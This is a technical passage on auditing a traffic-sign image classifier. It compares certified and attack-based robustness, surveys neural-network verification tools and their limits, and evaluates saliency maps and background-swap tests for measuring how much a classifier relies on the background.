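A classifier that meets the requirement above has survived AutoAttack and a long PGD run, but an attack that nobody has thought of yet could still break it. Verification tools instead try to prove, one image at a time, that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which they succeed.

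For the same images and the same budget,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The requirement is about robust accuracy, but for most networks nobody can compute it exactly. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and proofs give only a lower bound because a verifier can fail to prove that a robust image is robust.

### Reading the gap

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained several published CIFAR-10 networks and tested them with both proofs and attacks at an L∞ budget of 2/255. For one network, a quick proof method certified 50.1% of the images, and accuracy under attack was 68.8%. This network passes if the pass mark is 45%, and no later attack within the budget can make it fail on those images. It fails if the mark is 75%. If the mark is 60%, there is no verdict yet, because the true figure could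 be above or below it.

Auditors can narrow the gap from above with a stronger attack or from below with a slower proof method. The paper that introduced this network's training method reported proofs of robustness for 51.4% of images with a quick method and 63.2% with an exhaustive one, which would have settled the 60% case.

Exhaustive methods still run out of time on some images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Adding the undecided images to the proved ones gives an upper bound on the number of robust images.

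| Network | Proved robust | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

With a pass mark of 65%, the standard network passes and the wide one gets no verdict, although the wide one may be more robust. A requirement therefore has to state how undecided images count. Counting only images proven robust is the simplest rule, and it gives developers a reason to build networks that are easy to verify. It can also fail a good network, so the audit report should list undecided images separately from those on which an attack succeeded.

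A proof covers one image and the perturbed versions close to it. Certified accuracy on 2,580 images is still a result from a sample, so it needs the same one-sided test as any other score.

### Searching every case

Given enough time, complete verification either proves that no permitted change makes the classifier wrong or finds an altered image that does. Most tools are built for networks of ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which ReLUs were on (positive input) and which were off, the network would be linear, like the three-pixel classifier earlier, and a solver could find the worst permitted change exactly. But there can be far too many on-off patterns to check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only 300 ReLUs each, yet they allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits.

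One approach gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. Branch and bound usually copes better with larger networks:

1. The tool computes a quick lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class, across all permitted changes. If the bound is above zero, the image is robust.
2. If not, the tool picks a ReLU that could be on or off and treats the two possibilities as separate cases.
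3. It computes a new bound for each case, drops the cases with a positive bound and splits the others again.
4. It stops when no cases are left, when it finds a real counterexample or when time runs out.

When the budget is small, many ReLUs stay on or stay off for every allowed change to the input, so the tool never has to check both cases for them. With a larger budget, more ReLUs can switch, and each one can double the number of cases to check.

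No splitting rule is likely to make this fast for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a quick method for finding one in any ReLU network would also solve a large family of hard problems, including 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which on that range is zero only at 0 and 1. Finding a permitted input that makes every clause 1 and every such expression 0 is then the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

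VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this type because the organisers know the right answers in advance and can use them to catch a faulty verifier. Four tools solved all 100. NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and many practical cases are much easier.

### Interval bounds

Interval bounds are faster but less exact. The tool replaces each pixel value with a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. With a budget of 0.03, for example, a pixel value of 0.50 becomes the range 0.47 to 0.53. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b turns ranges with centres c and half-widths r into ranges with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the image is robust.

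The method is sound, meaning that whatever it declares robust is robust (leaving rounding errors aside). It is also incomplete, because it misses many robust images. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

for x between 0.2 and 0.6. The two ReLUs cancel, so y is always 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats them as if they could vary independently. It subtracts the largest value of the second from the smallest value of the first and gets 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.3 at the bottom, and 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 at the top. If y is the stop sign's lead over a speed limit, the range −0.3 to 0.5 leaves open whether the classifier can be fooled, although it can't. An auditor who recorded this as a failure would be wrong.

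Splitting the input tightens the bounds: two halves give −0.1 to 0.3 each, and eight equal pieces give 0.05 to 0.15, which is enough for a proof. But if each of 3,072 pixel values were cut into eight pieces, the number of boxes would have about 2,775 digits, so this approach works only for systems with a few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. For images, it is better to keep each bound as a formula in x for as long as possible, so that the two terms cancel. The leading verifiers do this and add branch and bound.

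Developers can also train a network so that its intervals stay narrow. This certified training minimises a loss computed from the bounds, which is never lower than the true worst loss, whereas adversarial training relies on attacks that may underestimate it. Many recent methods combine the two. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best results currently come from training with plain intervals, which is surprising given how loose they are.

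### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. The program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, lets the network classify them all and returns the class with the most votes. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the correct class wins a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

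R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is about 0.32.

The formula works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote can't change abruptly. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the right label from those that don't. Moving the image a distance R straight towards that boundary leaves the correct class with exactly half the votes.

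The true p is unknown, so the tester estimates it from a finite number of copies and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. To support p = 0.9 with 99.9% confidence from 1,000 copies, about 930 of them have to vote for the class. The number of copies also limits the radius. With σ = 0.25 and a unanimous vote, 100 copies support a radius of 0.38, 1,000 copies support 0.62, and 100,000 copies support 0.95. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the tester should expect up to two or three errors among 2,580 certificates.

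The certificate applies to the voting system and not to the original network, so it doesn't cover a car that runs the network once per sign. A car that runs the vote has to classify hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of every sign, and the noise itself may cause misreadings. The requirement has to specify σ, the number of copies and the treatment of close votes as part of the classifier being tested.

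Smoothing is also a poor match for the L∞ budget in the completed requirement, because its guarantee is in the L2 norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, so a radius of 0.32 guarantees protection only against L∞ changes of up to about 1.5 grey levels. Reaching a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.25 would take a unanimous vote of about four trillion copies. With σ = 1, a vote share of 96% would be enough, but noise that strong would obscure most signs. Smoothing is more attractive for large networks, because it works with almost any design, needs only enough memory to run the network, and lets the tester spread the copies over many machines.

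### What the tools manage now

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run verification tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. In July 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182, so it solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

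The table gives the winner's results on four very different sets of problems.

| Problems | Parameters per network | Permitted changes | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, five inputs | 13,000 | Ranges of flight data | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | L∞, 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | L∞, from 1 to 15 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
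| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone clearly doesn't decide the outcome. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but the tool proved every property.

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones. For the transformers, they left out every image that a strong PGD attack could break or a basic verifier could prove robust.

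The traffic-sign result is discouraging because no tool proved any of the 45 cases. The three networks distinguish the 43 GTSRB classes with ordinary accuracies of 96.5%, 95.3% and 81.5%. Their proposers picked three random test images per network and five budgets. Ladner and colleagues don't give the scale of the budgets, though grey levels out of 255 seem the only sensible reading. The tools refuted 36 cases, so the main problem was fragile networks rather than weak verifiers. The networks are unusual in rounding most of their weights to +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy, and their description mentions no training for robustness.

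Verification worked much better on the contest's two CIFAR-100 networks, one of which has nearly the same layout as the audited ResNet-18. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of their 200 cases, with 100 seconds per case. The networks' developers had used a verifier's bounds during training. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18, like the one in the 2023 audit, would probably do about as badly as the sign networks.

The next table shows the highest certified accuracy that the two papers report on standard datasets, all under the L∞ norm.

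| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Kaulen and colleagues' figures for MNIST and Tiny ImageNet are somewhat optimistic because they tuned the training settings on the test images, as is customary in the field. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were worse. They also found that progress at 8/255 has stalled, and that interval training from 2019 is still competitive when tuned properly.

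The third row matters most for an audit at 8/255. Only 1.3% of the images were undecided, so this network's robust accuracy can't be above 36.8%. The most robust network on RobustBench kept 75.3% under attack at the same budget, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. The RobustBench network's true robust accuracy may be lower, but it would have to be less than half that figure for the provable network to be the better choice. A requirement that accepted only certificates at this budget would push developers towards a network that misreads over 40% of unaltered pictures. Road signs are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller, but the requirement's author should measure it before demanding proofs.

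Computing time is a smaller obstacle. If 6.6% of 2,580 images reached a limit of 1,000 seconds each, they would take about 47 hours on one graphics card. Kaulen and colleagues cut their limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 and still selected the same set of best networks. For two of the methods, this took less than a sixth of the original computing time.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

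Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security and may even harm it. They accept the mathematics but object that words such as "guarantee" lead people to expect more than has been proved.

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same near an input, but the answer may be wrong. A classifier that calls every image a stop sign would have a certificate for every image. Attacked images can have certificates too, so a car can't use them to tell clean images from attacked ones. This is a serious objection to relying on certificates in operation, but a much weaker one in an audit, where the test images have labels and certified accuracy counts only correct answers.

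However, labels don't remove the problem when the budget is too large. The 94% for MNIST, the highest figure in the table of certified accuracies, uses a budget of 0.3. With that budget, Tramèr and colleagues could change how people read 26% of the digits. If that share holds for the whole test set, the network provably misreads altered versions of at least 20% of the digits.

A certificate can also fail to cover the relevant threat. An L2 certificate covers only far smaller L∞ changes, as the smoothing example showed, and neither an L2 nor an L∞ certificate covers a rotated sign or a sticker. Tools can prove robustness to some physical changes, but often only over tiny ranges. One set of VNN-COMP problems concerns a moving indoor camera, with movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

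Cullen and colleagues add that certificates help an attacker who can see them, because they show where not to search. Only the developer and the auditor should therefore see each image's certified radius.

Rounding is another weakness of robustness proofs. Cullen and colleagues mention it only in connection with data privacy, where rounding errors undermined proven guarantees, but there is direct evidence for neural networks too. Computers round after each operation, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and different chips add numbers in different orders. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports efficient ways to find inputs on which two verifiers' proofs were false. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out more generally that verifiers analyse an idealised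 network with exact numbers, while the product runs a rounded one. They built networks that behaved differently in different computing environments, and each of the ten verifier set-ups they tried missed some of the bad behaviour.

Those networks were deliberately built as traps. In an honestly built network, rounding should matter only when the correct class barely leads. An auditor can cover that case by requiring the proved lead to exceed the largest difference in scores between the verifier's computer and the car's chip, measured on the test images. This requirement isn't enough for a network built as a trap. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of a deployed network to depend on strong assumptions about its environment, such as a fixed order of operations, and they don't offer a finished method.

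Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP, the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. They can penalise a false proof only when somebody finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be right, but the organisers have no way of checking, because tools don't yet have to produce proofs that a separate program can verify. The organisers call requiring such proofs a long-term goal.

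Despite the critics' objections, only a certificate rules out attacks that nobody has tried. More than thirty published defences withstood their developers' attacks and then fell to better ones, which a valid proof for the same budget would have prevented. Cullen and colleagues consider the argument that partial protection is still protection, and answer that people who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other defences. This danger comes from how people describe certificates, and a requirement that states the norm, the budget and the exact system reduces it. For the narrow question of pixel changes within a budget, a sound proof is better evidence than any number of failed attacks.

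### Choosing between a proof and an attack

An attack test alone is enough when the classifier fails it, as in the 2023 audit, because no proof can raise the score. An attack test alone is also sensible for the current sign assistant, because the function only informs the driver, pixel attacks on it are unlikely, and training for provability at 8/255 would probably cause everyday misreadings that outnumber the attacks it prevents.

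A certificate is most worth demanding when the system has few inputs or a small budget, when an error could kill someone and no other safeguard would catch it, and when a capable attacker has time to adapt. Aircraft systems often fit this description. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that nobody can trace a network's learned parameters back to written requirements, as aviation standards expect for ordinary code. Formal proofs can make up for part of that missing evidence, because robustness is one of the few network properties that an engineer can specify exactly. A certificate is also worth demanding when a defence includes components that make attacks hard to run, provided a verifier can handle those components.

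Anyone who demands a certificate should demand an attack test as well. The attack is a cheap check on the proof: as Jung and Szyller note, a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a score from an attack test already allows for some failures. The two tests can also use different budgets. If the sign classifier controlled the car's speed, its maker might have to prove robustness at 2/255, where certified training costs less accuracy, and withstand attacks at 8/255. One network has to meet both marks, and training for one can hurt the other, so the author should set them from a reference network trained on German signs. The additional clause could read:

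> The tester runs the attacks at both budgets. The verifier then spends up to 1,000 seconds on each image that survived the attacks at 2/255. The classifier passes if it labels more than [first mark] of all images correctly under attack at 8/255 and the verifier proves more than [second mark] of all images robust at 2/255. Undecided images count as not proved. The verifier analyses the network at the numerical precision that the car uses, and every proved lead must exceed [tolerance]. If any attack succeeds on an image that the verifier certified as robust, all certificates are void until the tester finds the cause.

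## Limiting how much a classifier uses the background

A robustness test at 8/255 covers small changes to every pixel, but not large changes to the background around an unchanged sign, such as when a road crew moves a stop sign from a town street to a forest road.

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, and the background often helps. If most wildlife warning signs in the training data stand in front of trees, the classifier can get many of them right by recognising trees. It will also do well on test images from similar roads. It starts to make errors when a wildlife warning stands in front of a wall, or when some other triangular sign stands among trees.

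Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect on radar images. A network trained on complete images of ten military vehicles identified 99.1% of them. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained the network again. It got 73.3% right, compared with 10% by chance. On a second dataset, with 40 civilian vehicles, the network was 96.8% accurate in the places where the training images were taken and 22.8% accurate in new places. Hiding the background during training and testing raised accuracy in new places to 30.8%. The background had improved accuracy in familiar places and reduced it in new ones, but most of the drop between the two remained when the background was hidden.

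### How the auditors checked Req. 33

Req. 33 is the part of the 2023 audit that relates to a classifier's use of the background. It requires explanations of the model's decisions so that an auditor can compare the intended design with the trained model. Alagarswamy and colleagues adapted it from an ISO 26262 recommendation that engineers compare their model of a system with the finished system.

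They first had to write down the intended design, and chose the rule that a decision must depend on the sign's figure, colours or shape, or some combination of these. They then applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision, to 60 random images from each of the 43 classes. They looked at all 2,580 resulting saliency maps, found that the most important information lay in the centre of the image, and gave the verdict "pass".

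The team found that the maps highlight the centre of the image, whereas the rule is about the sign. The two usually coincide because GTSRB images are cropped to put the sign in the middle with a narrow margin around it, but a map that always highlights the centre would look just as good. The team also didn't specify in advance how much highlighted background would mean a fail, so a stricter auditor could have looked at the same maps and disagreed.

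Alagarswamy and colleagues suggest that a real audit could automatically test whether a model considers "a certain amount of background information". They don't specify the amount or how to measure it. A tester can try to measure it from saliency maps, or by changing the background and counting the errors.

### What Grad-CAM computes

An image network contains convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. As *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (2021) explains, each filter produces a feature map that records where the network found a certain feature and how strongly. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one:

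1. The program runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer of ResNet-18 produces 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells.
2. It computes how fast the score of the chosen class rises as each cell's value rises, and averages this over each map. The average is the map's weight, w_k.
3. It adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero.
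4. It enlarges the result to the size of the image and colours it.

The saliency s of the cell in row i and column j is therefore

s(i, j) = max(0, Σ w_k · A_k(i, j))

For example, suppose a cell contains one feature with strength 0.6 and weight 2, and another with strength 0.3 and weight −1. The cell's saliency is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

### The background share

To turn a map into a number, the tester needs a mask that marks which pixels belong to the sign. The background share is then

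background share = saliency outside the mask / total saliency

If the saliency values add up to 50 and the pixels outside the sign account for 10 of that, the share is 20%.

Whether a background share of 20% is low depends on how much of the image is background. If the sign fills 60% of the crop, a map that weights all parts of the image equally has a background share of 40%, so 20% is half the even map's share. If the sign fills 90% of the crop, an even map would have a share of 10%, so 20% means that the map favours the background. A limit should therefore apply to the map's background share divided by the fraction of the image that is background, which the tester calculates for each image.

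The baseline also depends on the sign's shape. A round sign fills about 79% of its bounding box and a triangular one only 50%. If the box fills 70% of the crop, an even map scores 45% for the round sign and 65% for the triangle. Warning signs would fail more often under one fixed limit for all signs, just because they are triangles.

The mask should extend slightly beyond the edge of the sign. Shape is part of the intended design, and a network can't detect an edge without using the pixels on both sides of it.

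### Saliency measurements on traffic signs

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the background share is useful for traffic signs. The researchers rendered six datasets of German signs, each with 82 classes, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. In three datasets, every sign stood in its most likely surroundings, so wildlife warnings appeared in the countryside and warnings about children in towns. In the other three, the surroundings were random. The datasets also differed in how much the camera angle varied.

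The team trained three network designs on each dataset and computed saliency maps for 16,400 test images. They used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which hides different combinations of image squares and estimates how much each square contributes to the score. They report the share of saliency on the sign, so the background share is the remainder. The last column of the table gives the largest drop in accuracy when a network trained on matching backgrounds was tested on random ones.

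| Network | Background share, Grad-CAM | Background share, Kernel SHAP | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8–10% | 26–27% | 0.09 points |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 16–31% | 36–38% | 0.11 points |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 37–49% | 34–37% | 0.09 points |

If an audit limited the background share to 20%, ResNet-50 would pass under Grad-CAM and fail under Kernel SHAP. ConvNeXt-Small would fail under both, even though random surroundings harmed it no more than they harmed ResNet-50. An audit with this limit would therefore reject a network that read over 99% of the signs correctly in any surroundings.

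Training on matching surroundings usually raised the background share, as expected. But in two of the nine comparisons, Grad-CAM gave a lower share after training on matching surroundings than after training on random ones, which contained no information about the sign. With frontal views, for example, ConvNeXt-Small had a share of 41% after training on matching surroundings and 45% after training on random ones.

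Under Kernel SHAP, the background share also varied with the shape of the sign, and was highest for triangular signs and lowest for rectangular ones. The team checked that the resolution of the maps did not cause this, but the area baseline alone could produce the same order. When they trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. They attribute this to networks using the border between sign and background when the outline helps to tell classes apart, which is not a fault.

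In these experiments, the background offered little help in classifying the signs. The signs were easy to read, and knowing whether one stands in a town or in the countryside barely narrows down the 82 classes. A network would be much more likely to rely on the background if all the examples of a rare sign in its dataset came from the same street. The small losses in the table therefore show that a high background share can be harmless, but they don't prove that every sign classifier is safe.

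### How a map can hide background use

The opposite error, where the map misses a network's reliance on the background, is more dangerous, and a coarse map makes it more likely. Each of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a round sign fills 60% of the crop, its edge runs through about half of the cells, and the tester needs a rule for dividing their saliency between sign and background. With an input of 32 by 32 pixels, a standard ResNet-18 ends in a single cell, so Grad-CAM on its last layer can't locate anything.

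A cell also depends on far more of the image than it covers. Because ResNet-18 stacks many layers of filters, each cell in its last layer depends on a region 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole input. The central cells can therefore carry information about trees in the corners. If the network used that information, Grad-CAM would highlight the centre, and the auditor would conclude that the network had relied on the sign.

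Centred signs add to the problem. Suppose a saliency map shows the same bell-shaped blob in the middle of every image, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the image's width. The map contains no information about the network, yet for a round sign that fills 60% of the crop, its background share is about 14%, far below the even map's 40%. Many other image collections also have centred subjects. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, cropped images around nine different points to see where the useful information lay. In two popular test sets, the best accuracy from central crops was up to 25 percentage points higher than from off-centre ones. A simple countermeasure is to repeat the saliency test with wider crops in which the sign sits near a corner, and check that the highlighted area moves with the sign.

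An auditor can also check whether the saliency map depends on what the network has learned. The auditor replaces the trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraws the map each time. If the map barely changes, it mostly reflects edges in the picture or the design of the network, so it is not evidence about the decision. Some saliency methods fail this check. Plain Grad-CAM generally passes, but any audit that relies on maps should still include the check because it takes only minutes.

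A developer could even train a network to produce saliency maps that look harmless. Adding the background share to the loss function rewards the network for moving saliency onto the sign. The network can do this while still using the background, because the central cells can carry information from the corners. Rajhans and Khawarev cite work in which researchers deliberately manipulated the explanations of SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods. Their own experiments on security data show that explanations can also shift without such training. The ZOO attack barely changed the phishing detector's answers but considerably altered the explanations for them.

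### Replacing the background

Changing the image avoids these problems because the tester observes the classifier's outputs rather than interpreting a map. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, developed the best-known tests of this kind. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. They then cut out the objects and recombined them with different backgrounds.

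In one experiment, networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, while guessing would give 11%. This measures how much information the backgrounds in a dataset contain, which is useful to know before training, but not how much of it a finished product uses, because these networks had nothing else to learn from. The same applies to Shaya's 73.3%.

To measure how much classifiers use the background, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto two backgrounds, one from another image of the same class and one from an image of a random class. They tested networks trained on ordinary photographs on both sets of images, and call the difference in accuracy the BG-gap. The table shows the BG-gap for two ResNet-50 networks.

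| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| BG-gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks were almost equally accurate on the original photographs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that one depended on the background more than twice as much as the other.

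The table also shows why the test needs the same-class background as a control. Pasting leaves rough edges, cuts off parts of the object and mixes different lighting. For the first network, accuracy fell by 14 points even when the new background came from the same class as the object. A tester who compared only the original photographs and the random backgrounds would have wrongly attributed the full 20-point drop to the change of background.

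Random backgrounds measure the average effect, but carefully chosen ones cause far more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect backgrounds made the network label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. An attacker has less control over what stands behind a road sign, but could put up a poster next to it.

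More accurate networks can make more use of the background. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on ImageNet photographs with the main object covered by a white patch. ResNet-18 still named the covered object in 0.89% of the images, and the most accurate network in their main comparison did so in 5.88%. But the more accurate networks also performed better when the background changed. They seem to extract more information from every part of the image. A driver needs the classifier to read a sign correctly even in the wrong surroundings, and a classifier that can guess the sign from its surroundings may still do this.

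### Adding noise to one region at a time

Instead of cutting and pasting, a tester can add random noise to the sign and to the background separately, and see which lowers accuracy more. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues did this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), using photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles. They used seven strengths of noise and repeated each test ten times, which gave about 350,000 trials per network.

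Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so RFS always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate with a noisy background and 60% accurate with a noisy object. The average is 75%, and RFS is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, so the classifier depends mostly on the object. If the accuracies were 70% and 80% instead, RFS would be −0.2, and the classifier would depend more on the background.

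Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the groups tested, so they relied on the background more than ordinary ResNets did. The size of the budget used in training made little difference. The traffic-sign classifier's developer will almost certainly need adversarial training to meet the requirement of 70% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and that training could make the classifier more dependent on the background. The experiments used animals and vehicles rather than signs, so the effect may not carry over, but the possibility is a good reason to run both tests on the same release.

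Moayeri and colleagues also compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps with the outlines of the objects. On average, the maps overlapped the objects similarly for all the networks, even though their RFS differed greatly. An auditor with only the maps would have missed the difference between the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks.

### Artefacts of cutting and pasting

The choice of new background can change the result as much as the choice of classifier. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with plain white backgrounds and to 46% with textured ones. On another dataset, it fell from 94% to 85% with white backgrounds and to 74% with textured ones. A requirement that specifies only "a different background" would let the tester choose the easier white one.

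A blank background is also unlike anything on the road, and some types of classifier are much less accurate on it than others. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested a classifier built from an image generator, which reconstructs the picture under each possible label and picks the label with the smallest error. With the background removed, it was 81.30% accurate, compared with 97.14% for an ordinary network. The reconstruction error is summed over all pixels, so large background areas can outweigh the object.

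Covering the sign to test the background alone can still reveal the class if the mask follows the sign's outline. A black octagon on a photograph of a street corner still indicates a stop sign. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) masked a garden spider in a photograph, and the network began to recognise a garden spider in the surrounding web. The same thing happened when the spider was painted out before the mask was applied, so the network was probably responding to the mask's outline. This was a single image, but the risk is obvious for signs, whose shapes are standardised. Shaya avoided this problem by covering every vehicle with a square of the same size. As a control, Shaya also trained a network on the position of the square alone, which got 5.2% right on the 40-class dataset, compared with 2.5% by chance. Position therefore provided a little information, but far less than the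 background, which gave 63.3%.

Pasting one sign over another causes a similar leak. If the tester pastes a triangular sign over a round one, parts of the round sign remain visible at the sides. The backgrounds should therefore come from parts of the camera image that contain no sign, such as the area just beside one. The tester should also paste at the camera's full resolution, before the classifier's code shrinks the picture, because even a seam one pixel wide takes up a lot of space in an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

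Rendering removes the seams altogether. Sielemann and colleagues used the software behind *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a set of computer-generated German signs that closely resembles GTSRB. In this software, the surroundings also light the sign, which looks realistic, but a new background therefore changes the sign's colours too. Any background test with rendered signs has to separate the two effects, for instance by using surroundings with similar light.

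The most convincing way to check composite images is to compare them with photographs of real objects. A tester can mount a sign on a movable stand, photograph it in a town, in a forest and beside a motorway, and then make composites that imitate the same scenes. If the classifier makes about the same errors on the photographs and the composites, the composites are a fair substitute for moving thousands of signs.

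### Which evidence to use for the verdict

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness | Best use in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background share of a saliency map | Where a chosen method locates the evidence for a decision | Depends on the method and need not match the errors | Finding suspicious images |
| New network trained on backgrounds alone | Information in the dataset's backgrounds | Doesn't test the product | Checking the data before training |
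| Swapped backgrounds | Errors caused by different surroundings | Artefacts of pasting | The verdict |
| Noise on sign or background | Relative sensitivity to the two regions | Random noise is rare on roads | A quick cross-check |

Auditors should decide whether a classifier passes by swapping the backgrounds of test images and counting the wrong answers. Wrong answers are what a requirement is supposed to limit, and another auditor can repeat the test with the same composites. A developer can dispute whether the composites are realistic, but both sides can settle that by photographing a movable sign against different backgrounds. They can't settle whether Grad-CAM or Kernel SHAP gives the true background share, because nobody has an independent measurement of what the network used.

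Saliency maps are more useful once the errors are known. Moayeri and colleagues sorted images by how little of the saliency fell on the object and found that networks used water to classify ships and twigs to classify birds. A swap test would have revealed the errors but not the networks' use of water. In a master's thesis on detection errors, Kolb (2025) similarly found that saliency maps narrowed the search for a cause, but that establishing the cause took further analysis.

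On this view, the pass for Req. 33 was probably correct but poorly supported. Sielemann and colleagues' ResNet-50, a larger relative of the audited ResNet-18, put little saliency on the background and lost at most 0.09 points in random surroundings. The audited network may well behave the same way. The team can't confirm this from its 2,580 maps, but it could have done so with a swap test on the same images.

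### When context is legitimate

Some use of the background is legitimate. BSI points out that AI systems need contextual information to deal with traffic signs that an attacker projects onto a wall. A real sign has a pole, stands at a certain height beside the road and usually matches the map. A system that ignored everything outside the face of the sign would accept a projected sign as real. A strict limit on background use could therefore make a car easier to attack.

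The conflict largely disappears if the requirement separates two decisions. The first is what the sign shows, which the surroundings should hardly affect, since a 50 sign shows the same limit in front of trees or houses. The second is whether the sign is real and applies to this car, for which the surroundings are essential. In a typical traffic-sign assistant, the classifier makes the first decision from a tight crop that contains little useful context. The detector, or a later check against the map, can make the second with the whole scene available. The background limit should then apply to the classifier, and the tests with posters and projections to the whole assistant.

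Some networks both classify signs and can reject an image as "not a valid sign". A composite is a fake sign, so rejecting it may be correct. For these networks, the tester should count rejections separately from confusions between signs, and use real signs on a movable stand instead of composites.

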